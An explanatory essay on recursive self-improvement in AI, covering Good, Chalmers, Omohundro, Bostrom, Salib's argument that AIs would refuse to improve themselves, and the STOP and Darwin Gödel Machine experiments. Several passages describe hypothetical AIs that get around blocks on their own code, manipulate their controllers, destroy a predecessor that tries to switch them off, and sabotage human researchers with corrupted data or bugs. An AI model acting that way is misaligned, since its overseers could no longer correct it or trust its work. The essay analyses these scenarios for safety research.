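# How likely general-purpose AI systems are to undergo rapid recursive self-improvement

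## What recursive self-improvement means and what is being asked

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which can then do the same better or faster. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about the idea since at least 1959. Until recently it was a thought experiment, because no machine could do much of the work of building AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, reports that AI now writes most new code at several leading AI companies. It also reports that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

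The question is how likely general-purpose AI systems are to enter a fast loop of self-improvement. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, and its maker built it for ordinary uses rather than to improve itself. An example is a model that a company sells access to, and that customers use to repair software, draft letters and summarise contracts. Perhaps only a purpose-built self-improver would enter such a loop, meaning a system designed mainly to improve its own code, training or successor. (The ambitious version has an older name, "seed AI".) For either kind of system, whether a loop starts and whether it runs fast are separate questions.

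### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers usually date to 1965, reasoned in three steps:

1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
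2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument moves from what the machine could do (step 2) to what would happen (step 3). This assumes that the machine, and each of its successors, will actually design machines. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010), where he expects a sequence of ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". He uses the term "defeater" for anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. His conclusion that superintelligence will arrive holds only "absent defeaters".

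Good had thought about this step before he wrote the famous passage. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he remarked that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he described humans educating the machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In Good's picture the machine needs no ambition to improve, because its owners give it the task, so the picture could apply even to a coding model with no evident ambitions.

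The argument does not give a date. Good guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay and, according to Chalmers, 2000 in the later one.

"Intelligence explosion" now refers only to recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last and capability far exceeds human level. Recursive self-improvement could therefore begin without leading to an intelligence explosion.

### What a model would have to improve

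A current language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures how well it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Further training then shapes the model for use. One method of further training gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforces the kind of text that led to correct answers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

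All of this takes computing power, or compute. The training run uses a lot of it (training compute), and so do the many smaller trials researchers run to test which ideas are worth using in a training run (experiment compute).

Ordinary use does not normally change a model's weights, so "improving itself" cannot just mean thinking hard or practising. Somebody or something has to find a better training method, better data or more efficient code, test it, and then obtain the compute to train new weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts better designs and better data among the mechanisms of recursive improvement. It also includes teamwork, in which many copies of a model may divide the labour and specialise, as people do in a firm, which can leave the individual model unchanged.

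AI R&D is the research and engineering that improves AI systems, and a good part of it resembles the work coding models already do for paying customers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes it as finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use models. The paper argues that much of this work reduces to software engineering. This overlap is the main reason to take the question seriously for general-purpose systems. Developers trained models to code because customers wanted it, so the relevant skill appeared without anyone having to aim at self-improvement.

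The overlap is only partial, though. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists other people who help make a model: systems engineers who scale small prototypes up to production, staff who hunt for new training data, and safety teams who check the result. The article suggests it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

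### Three processes with one name

Companies disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. The term is used for at least three different processes.

In one version of recursive self-improvement, a single system rewrites itself. This is the oldest version and the one in most fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea of seed AI, a system designed to understand and modify itself. The strictest version is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

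Recursive self-improvement can also mean that an AI system builds its successor. The old model stays as it was, and training produces a new one. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the term as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In the article, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, compares the process to a family line, in which a current AI produces a child and then asks the child to produce a child of its own.

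In the remaining process, a company's AI tools speed up its research. People still run the laboratory, while the models write code, run experiments and check results. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that this has been going on for years, because researchers use each generation of models to write code for the next. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see it as the more mundane use of tools in a workflow that humans drive.

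The company case can be called self-improvement only if the "self" is the whole arrangement of models, people and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts this usage, provided that the improvements from one cycle contribute to the capacity for further improvement. More AI participation does not by itself show that this condition is met.

That condition excludes much of the research published under that heading. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that researchers use "self-improvement" even for a model that revises its own answer before giving it. Yudkowsky's sense of the term, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, requires a growing capacity to improve, not just better performance at a task. A model that gets better at translating Portuguese has taken a recursive step only if the change also makes it better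 at producing the next improvement.

### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026 Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, proposed a simpler division. He calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more railway, and software engineers use software to write software. Ball regards weak recursion as the historical norm, and finds it easier to think of technologies it has sped up than ones it has not.

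Recursion is strong when a technology can plan and develop its successor on its own. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people do not qualify, because although each generation adds to the knowledge the next one starts from, parents do not design better brains for their children. Ball drew the distinction in response to an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. He saw good evidence of weak recursion in the assessment and almost none of strong recursion.

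The division helps separate what has happened from what people fear, but it does not separate fast improvement from slow. Ball allows that weak recursion could make AI capability rise faster over the coming year than it ever has. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason why greater autonomy need not mean faster improvement. It argues that improvement begins to amplify itself when a gain in AI research ability adds more to later productivity than the growing difficulty of the work takes away, and that this point is not tied to any particular level of intelligence. A laboratory full of people with very good tools might reach it, while a fully autonomous system might fall short, in which case its line of successors would eventually end.

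There is also a wide middle ground. Even if a model does nine tenths of the research, this is still weak recursion by Ball's definitions as long as managers choose the goals.

### Splitting the likelihood

"How likely is rapid recursive self-improvement?" is easier to handle in four parts:

1. The system can do AI research well enough to produce a better system.
2. It does so, because people direct it to or because it chooses to.
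3. The gains compound, so that each improvement makes the next one easier by at least as much as the work has become harder.
4. They compound fast.

Parts 1 and 2 determine whether a loop starts, and parts 3 and 4 determine whether it grows or fades, and how fast. Each part's probability is conditional on the earlier parts being true, so the probability of the whole is the product of all four. For example, someone who gives each part 80% should give the whole about 41%. People who disagree about the total may therefore still agree on three of the four parts.

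Part 1 does not require a system that excels at everything. Chalmers points out that a machine well below human level overall would be enough if it could design a significantly better one and its successors could do the same. He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires only a capacity that amplifies itself and other capacities that increase with it. His example of a self-amplifying capacity is programming ability.

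For part 2, the two routes require different evidence. If a model would have to choose to improve itself, its goals matter, and the question is whether self-improvement would be an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps achieve its other goals. If people direct the model to improve itself, its goals matter much less and the plans of AI companies matter a great deal.

Chalmers thinks Part 3 is the most promising place for an opponent to object. Good's reasoning relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it also becomes better, by a proportionate amount, at designing other intelligent systems. Suppose instead that a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would be more intelligent than the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

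A loop also needs some way to tell which changes are improvements. Zittrain raises this in the Harvard Gazette and notes that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", which could make later generations very different from the first. Salvaggio, who is more doubtful, compares a closed loop of near-identical models to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where the sound soon breaks up into noise. His analogy is not a measurement, and it applies less well to work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a separate survey with the same main title as the one above, finds that existing systems can, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

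Part 4 concerns takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People have used "fast" to mean very different lengths of time. Chalmers allowed centuries for reaching human-level AI, then decades for getting from there to AI more intelligent than any human, and decades more for getting from that to superintelligence. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for each of the last two steps, and noted that some people would say days for the final one.

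The extreme case rests on what he calls a speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules that out, and much of the delay may also not depend on how fast the designers think, since a training run or an experiment occupies the same chips for the same time however quickly somebody thought of it. But Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, stressed to Fortune that AI works so much faster than people that the process speeds up as AI takes on more of it.

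### One system or the whole world

The probability that a particular AI system will undergo rapid recursive self-improvement can differ from the probability that at least one system will. Suppose there are 100 general-purpose systems, each with a 1% chance of doing so. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is about 63%. Real systems are not independent, because their makers use similar methods and chips, so the true figure could be far lower. A single case may be enough to affect the whole world, and it could just as easily come from a purpose-built system as from a general-purpose one.

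The two kinds of system also overlap more than the definitions suggest. Anthropic sells Claude for ordinary work and also uses it to develop the next Claude. Although the model is general-purpose, the system of agents, tests and compute around it inside the company may exist solely to build better models. A claim that general-purpose systems will or will not improve themselves could therefore refer to the model that customers use or to the same model as used inside the company that develops it.

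Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Their choice of similar cases, called the reference class, can determine the forecast. If AI belongs with iron, railways and software, there are many past cases, and people stayed in charge of the next version in all of them. If it belongs with technologies that develop their own successors, the class is empty on Ball's account, so the base rate is undefined rather than zero.

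## Whether a system with an ordinary goal would want to improve itself

If nobody tells a general-purpose system to improve itself, a self-improvement loop can start only if the system chooses to improve itself. Many classic writers on AI risk expect that it would. Their reasoning is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so even a system built to play chess or run a paperclip factory has a reason to make itself more capable. Self-improvement would then be an instrumental goal, one pursued as a means to another. Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it chooses actions because they lead to it, whether or not it has feelings.

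### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known form of the argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) wrote that "almost all AIs" would have drives towards self-knowledge and self-improvement. He explained the idea with a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008. The argument runs roughly as follows:

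1. The robot takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, which is to play chess well. Omohundro defines an intelligent system this way, and it does not matter to him how engineers built it.
2. Once the robot is powerful enough, one thing it can do is change its own software or hardware.
3. A change that makes its search for good moves more efficient will help in every later game.
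4. The robot therefore has a strong reason to look for such changes and make them.
5. A bad change could also last forever, especially one that altered the goal itself. The robot therefore has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on Omohundro's website, frames this step as a comparison of effort and benefit. The system has to discover and install an improvement only once but benefits from it for the rest of its life, so it gains more the earlier it makes the change.

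Omohundro also thought that engineers could not easily stop this. If they blocked the robot's access to its own code, it would look for a way around the block. It might build a separate program to do the calculations it could not do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify the new layer. He expected similar workarounds if engineers made the robot averse to changing itself.

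The argument relies on the system behaving like an ideal decision-maker. Omohundro expected this because a system that examined itself would have an incentive to remove flaws such as circular preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles without ever ending up better off. In the limit, a system that removed such flaws would act as if it were maximising a utility function, which is a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.

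### Bostrom's more careful version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes Omohundro's drives in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). He then argues that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will pursue them (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). The five he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

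Cognitive enhancement is the instrumental goal that matters most for self-improvement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make a system more likely to achieve its goal, whether that is making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom avoids calling such goals "drives" because the word suggests a psychological urge. He notes that people do not have a drive to complete their tax returns, although doing so helps with most of their other plans.

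He also adds qualifications that summaries of the argument tend to leave out. An agent has no reason to seek forms of intelligence that do not help with its goal. If it can get reliable expert advice, it may have little need for intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes a lot of resources to acquire or run, it may prefer to have less. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He also doubts that agents must remove every inconsistency from their beliefs, since an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit an inconsistency loses little by keeping it.

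Bostrom expects an agent to place a *very high* value on cognitive enhancement in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. A model asked to fix a payroll program does not fit that description. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a broader claim that omits both conditions: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

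A system might also not improve itself even if doing so would help it reach its goal. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin gives part of the reason in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. But a great many actions raise that probability slightly, and an agent with limited time will take very few of them. Whether it improves itself therefore depends on whether self-improvement is better than its other options.

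Even an agent that seeks greater capability won't necessarily start a recursive loop. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) divides improvements in capability into better hardware, better software and a better model of the world. A coding agent can improve its model of the world just by reading a customer's documentation.

### What the system would have to be like

The argument applies to a particular system only if the system has lasting goals and plans far enough ahead for an improvement to be useful. The system must also have enough information about how it works to find an improvement, and access to whatever it would need to change. Finally, it must have no easier way to get the same benefit.

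Some arithmetic illustrates the first two conditions. Suppose a job would take T hours, and an improvement would make the system s times as fast. The job would then take T/s hours, so the improvement is worth making only if it takes less than T(1 − 1/s) hours to make. Doubling the system's speed on a ten-hour job saves five hours, which doesn't justify spending several weeks training a new model. If doubling its speed takes six months, the job must take more than a year at the original speed for the improvement to save time overall. A system with a bounded task may therefore have no reason to improve itself, even if it is a perfect planner. If the job has no end, the savings keep growing, so almost any improvement is worth making, provided that the system values the distant future as much as the present.

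Many current systems may not have a lasting goal. A language-model agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools until a task is complete. The goal is given as text in the instructions and ends with the task, and another customer can give the same model a different goal a second later. Omohundro's step 3 depends on someone or something receiving the benefits in later years, and it is hard to say what that would be for such an agent.

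Training may also give a model some more durable goals of its own, in which case the argument could apply. But the argument also requires those goals to be stable. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies notes that Bostrom allows agents to change their final goals in some situations, such as to win the trust of partners. The commentary suggests that if final goals are that easy to change, arguments that treat them as stable and overwhelming are weaker.

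The knowledge condition rules out traditional chess programs, which represent only the board. It is less of an obstacle for language models, whose training text includes a lot about machine learning. Neither a model nor the people who train it can read its weights and see what they do, but people still produce better models. A system that planned to build a successor could work the same way, so it would need less self-knowledge than Omohundro's robot.

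A customer's copy of a commercial model normally cannot rewrite the weights on the company's servers. Omohundro would answer that a capable enough system would find a way around this limit. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) lists some indirect routes, including manipulating the people in control, influencing the development of a future AI and exploiting bugs. This answer applies only if the system is already very capable, so it is more relevant to later rounds of improvement than to the first. However, a model that an AI company uses to work on the company's training code already has part of the necessary access, because its job requires it.

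### Whether somebody has to design the motive in

Sceptics conclude from this that a system that learns to do a task well will not also set out to redesign itself unless a developer deliberately builds that in. Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in an interview for *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019). In his view, ordinary training is a kind of self-improvement but not the real thing, because the system cannot fundamentally change its own design, and people have to supply the new code and the new training algorithm.

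Kumar did not think this would last. He expected that any highly competent agent would be capable of explicit self-improvement, however people had first built it. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the agent would be motivated to improve itself.

The stronger reply is that an open-ended task gives a system a motive to improve itself even if the developer doesn't. A customer who tells an agent to make as much money as it can has given it a goal with no natural stopping point. Even a goal that sounds limited may not have one. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises its chance of success will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do and checking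 has no relevant downside.

That last condition matters a lot in practice because paid work comes with deadlines and spending limits, and an agent that stops when the work is good enough will not behave like Bostrom's maximiser. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a developer must intend self-improvement, but it does not show that every capable system will have the motive. Somebody still has to give the system a goal that is open-ended in effect, and let it run long enough, with enough resources, to act on it.

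### Salib's argument that AI would refuse

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He reaches this unusual conclusion from the common arguments for fearing advanced AI, which he accepts. Salib first posted the paper in May 2023 and last revised it in October 2024. Its evidence about the models of the time comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

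The argument depends on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intends. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for systems more capable than people, and a misaligned one could be extremely dangerous to its makers. Salib points out that this reasoning also applies when the maker is an AI. Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware that the old one runs on. When the old system tries to switch it off, the new system destroys the old one, because it cannot collect steel while switched off.

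Salib considers several ways the first system could try to solve this by giving its successor the same goal, and finds a problem with each.

The first system could copy its objective function, the formula that scores a system during training, into its successor. But that formula will probably score each system only on the paperclips it makes itself. The two systems would then compete for the same metal, and the successor would be better at getting it.

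Alternatively, the two could share a single objective function, or the first system could retrain itself rather than build a new one. The difficulty in both cases is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. Similarly, a system trained to make paperclips might really have learned to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but this would be a disaster for a system that values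 bending. The first system also could not simply copy its real goals across, because they are spread over billions of weights that it cannot interpret.

An AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself. But if the original's goal refers to itself (bend as much metal as *I* can), each copy is another competitor. Large groups, such as companies and governments, also tend to behave in ways that no member intended. Salib concedes that faster hardware carries relatively little risk. But he adds that people might notice an AI trying to build a chip factory, and that running much faster could itself change a system's priorities.

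*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes essentially the same argument as Salib. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the "tiling problem", in which an AI has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy. The successor might be malicious, and the first system also has to judge something it is not intelligent enough to predict in detail. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, a theoretical analysis, finds that imperfect optimisation can make alignment deteriorate exponentially as an agent modifies itself, while incomplete knowledge does not.

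### When a system would hold back

Not every system would recognise the risk of improving itself. Salib's prediction depends on the order in which a system gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that risk, and aligning the improved version.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
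| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers it by far the most likely that systems will become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to align their successors, because he expects easier abilities to appear before harder ones. To recognise the risk, a system needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do advanced machine-learning research. Building an aligned successor is harder still, because few of the ways to build a capable successor would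 produce an aligned one. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, a small number can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 also fitted it, since it could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine-learning research.

It is not clear why the danger rating is "low" in one of the last three rows and "high" in the other two, since in all three the system can already align a successor by the time it can build one. This matters little to Salib's argument, because he thinks all three cases are unlikely. He reasons that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

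Salib predicts from the likely order that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That qualification makes the prediction difficult to test. People have continued to build better models since 2024, but this does not refute Salib, because he says explicitly that people could push past the plateau themselves. Their continued work does make the plateau less useful as a forecast.

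The final part of the argument concerns groups. AI systems might end up in an arms race, as AI companies arguably have, even if each would prefer to hold back. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people do. They might show each other their code, or predict each other's choices because they are exact copies, and at first there would be very few of them to coordinate. They might also obstruct human researchers by corrupting data, inserting bugs or producing misleading results. They would share our reasons to fear a more powerful AI, and would also worry that their owners tend to retire old models once better ones arrive.

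In his paper, Salib calls self-improvement "somewhat unlikely" even once it becomes feasible. On a Lawfare podcast, he said the danger should be "somewhat lower" than the standard story suggests if systems learn to recognise the risk first.

### Replies to Salib

A system could start with changes that are unlikely to affect its goals. It could add memory, use faster chips, gather better information or train narrow models for particular tasks. It could also run temporary copies of itself and delete them when they finish. Each safe step might make it better at checking the next one. Salib's concession about hardware partly supports this reply. The reply seems to be a serious problem for the idea of a plateau at human level, since a human-level system that ran much faster and in many more copies would be a lot more powerful than a person.

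The reply has limits. Kumar considered a rule allowing only modifications that seem safe, such as processor and memory upgrades, but warned that telling safe modifications from unsafe ones is extremely complicated. Keeping a backup would not fully solve the problem either, because if an update changed the system's goals, the new version might not restore the old one.

Some goals may be easier to pass on than Salib assumes. His argument is strongest when a system's real goals are hidden in its weights. An agent that takes its goal from written instructions could give the same instructions to a successor. The successor might misinterpret them, but the first agent could test it on many examples before relying on it. Researchers are also developing tools for this kind of check. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measurements and safeguards for monitoring both quality and alignment while a system improves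 itself. If such tools work, they would help human developers and also give a cautious AI one less reason to delay improving itself.

A more basic objection is that a system may not care whether its goals survive. Salib's argument requires an agent that values its present goals and anticipates a world in which something else is in charge. An agent told to make a piece of code run faster on a particular chip would probably reorder some operations, run tests and measure the result. It would be odd for it to ask whether someone will use the code to train a rival. Salib expects self-improving systems to be aware of their goals, and he excludes systems without this awareness from his argument. Yet an unaware or indifferent system could still do useful AI research. The same indifference also removes the motive for self-improvement that Omohundro describes, so the system would neither seek self-improvement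 nor resist it.

Competition might also lead a system to build a successor. If it expects another company's AI to build one anyway, it might prefer a successor over which it has some influence. A single willing system could be enough to break universal restraint. Salib argues that AIs could coordinate, but one of the mechanisms he proposes depends on their being able to understand each other's code. He acknowledges that this may be a hard interpretability problem, and it is closely related to the problem that made AIs afraid of successors. Exact copies of a model would not face it, but they could not commit another company's models to restraint.

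People may also tell AI systems to do the work of improving AI. For general-purpose systems this is probably the most important reply, because AI companies want better models and already use their current ones to help make them. A model's reluctance would then matter only if it led to refusal or sabotage, and a company would presumably treat either as a fault to correct. How models actually behave in such situations has to be tested. Salib accepts that people might use narrow, unaware systems to improve AI and calls this a serious danger, but he does not count it as *self*-improvement. That is reasonable for an argument about motive, but the process could still be recursive under the broader definition, which counts the people, models and computers together as the self.

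Finally, Salib identifies a reason against self-improvement, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose a successor would achieve m times as much of the system's goal as the system would if the successor is aligned, and nothing if it is misaligned. If the probability of misalignment is d, the system expects to gain by building the successor whenever (1 − d) × m is greater than 1. For a successor that would be ten times as effective, the system should accept any risk below 90%. But if a system already has a 95% chance of completing a limited task, an aligned successor could raise this to at most 100%, so the system should refuse to build one if the risk is above 5%.

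This simple model assumes that the system cares only about expected results, which may not be true of real systems. But it suggests that Salib's argument is strongest for systems with bounded goals, which have little motive to improve themselves anyway, and weakest for the open-ended maximisers that worried Omohundro.

### Cheaper ways to reach the same goal

A system can also pursue its goal in more ordinary ways than improving itself. To double its output, the paperclip system could buy a second machine, use a specialised scheduling program, ask an engineer or rent more computing power. These options have fairly predictable costs, and none requires the system to change its goals or create a rival. Redesigning itself is slower, less certain and, if Salib is right, more dangerous.

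Omohundro expected AIs to seek resources as well as to improve themselves, since space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom agrees in the case of a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could eventually acquire resources with very little effort. But he notes that agents without the technology to do this may not find it worthwhile to seek more, and that competitors may already have taken what is available. Similarly, he thinks a better technology is worth adopting only if its benefits outweigh the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with everything else.

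For a system with limited abilities, using tools therefore seems the more natural first step in most cases. Self-improvement becomes more attractive when the system is limited by its own reasoning and no available tool or expert can make up for it. It is more attractive still if the same weakness will recur in thousands of later tasks.

The options overlap somewhat, however. Computing power can run a factory or train a successor. A system might build a narrow AI tool to save time on its main task, and the tool might later prove useful for AI research. The system could then contribute to recursive self-improvement without having had it as a goal. It could also do considerable harm by taking resources, even if it never became more intelligent.

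The instrumental argument that a system would want to improve itself is fairly persuasive for a capable agent that has a lasting, open-ended goal, plans far ahead, and has some way to change itself or build a successor it can trust. The argument gives much less reason to expect self-improvement from a model that completes short tasks for customers, unless someone asks for it.

Neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's establishes how fast self-improvement would go. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to hurry, but if each improvement takes more resources than the last and yields less, even a single-minded system will eventually do better to play chess than to keep improving itself. Salib's worries would slow self-improvement further, since a cautious system would have to check each successor before handing over to it. A company that directs an indifferent model to do AI research avoids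 that delay, but it still has to pay for the experiments and the computing power.

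## Systems built to improve themselves, compared with the rest

Developers can build an AI system specifically to improve itself. Such a system is programmed to produce new versions of itself and keep the good ones, so it does not have to work out that greater ability would help it reach some other goal. Very few AI systems are of this kind, but they provide the most direct experimental evidence on whether recursive self-improvement can start.

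### Seed AI and the Gödel machine

Seed AI was a plan rather than a working program. Yudkowsky set it out in 2001 and 2007, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*. Programmers would write a fairly modest AI that could read and understand its own source code. It would fix its inefficiencies, and the improved version would then find flaws the earlier one had missed.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave a mathematically precise design for a system that rewrites itself. His machine starts with two programs, one that works on the task and one that searches for proofs. It works as follows:

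1. Programmers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, its environment and a utility function, which counts computing time as a cost.
2. While the first program works on the task, the second generates pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a possible proof about it.
3. The proof has to establish that switching to the replacement now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
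4. As soon as the machine finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The replacement may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

Step 3 is a strict test because leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching longer and finding a better rewrite. A rewrite that passes must therefore also beat waiting for a later one, which is why Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal.

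The machine's changes to itself are optimal only relative to what it can prove. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some real improvements, and one with limited time and memory would have to ignore many more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change is an improvement. For example, a coding agent would seem to benefit from a tool for running tests, but a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, so the tool has to be tried to find out whether it helps.

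Working systems therefore use tests instead of proofs. This makes them possible to build, but a test can wrongly approve a change.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to a scaffold, a program that calls a language model several times and uses the answers. They started with a short program called the seed improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the seed improver prompts GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score.

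The trick is to give the improver its own code to improve. Its score is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks. If I₀ is the seed improver, L the language model and û this average score, then each round computes

I(t) = I(t−1) applied to (û, I(t−1), L).

In other words, the current improver uses the model to rewrite itself, and the result does the rewriting in the next round.

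The main practice task was to infer a hidden rule about strings of ten bits from examples that included some errors. Across five runs, the average score on new instances rose over one to three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from a four-round run on five other tasks without changing it further. It beat the seed improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a type of logic puzzle called 3SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

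Zelikman and colleagues say this is not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4's weights stayed fixed. The rewrites mostly added known search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. The experiment was too short to show where the gains would level off. The score could fall from one round to the next within a run, partly because an improver that is better at improving other programs is not necessarily better at improving itself.

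The result depended heavily on the model. With GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open model, the same loop made the improver worse.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a complete coding agent. Zhang and colleagues gave it an archive of agents, so that it could return to an older version if a newer one turned out to be a dead end. The loop has five steps:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files.
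2. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent has some chance.
3. The parent examines records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
4. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
5. The new agent attempts some of the benchmark. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

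The first agent solved 20% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark illustrates how picking the best of many agents by their scores tends to overstate that agent's ability.

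Most of the changes were practical. The edit tool became able to show part of a file instead of all of it, and the agent began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

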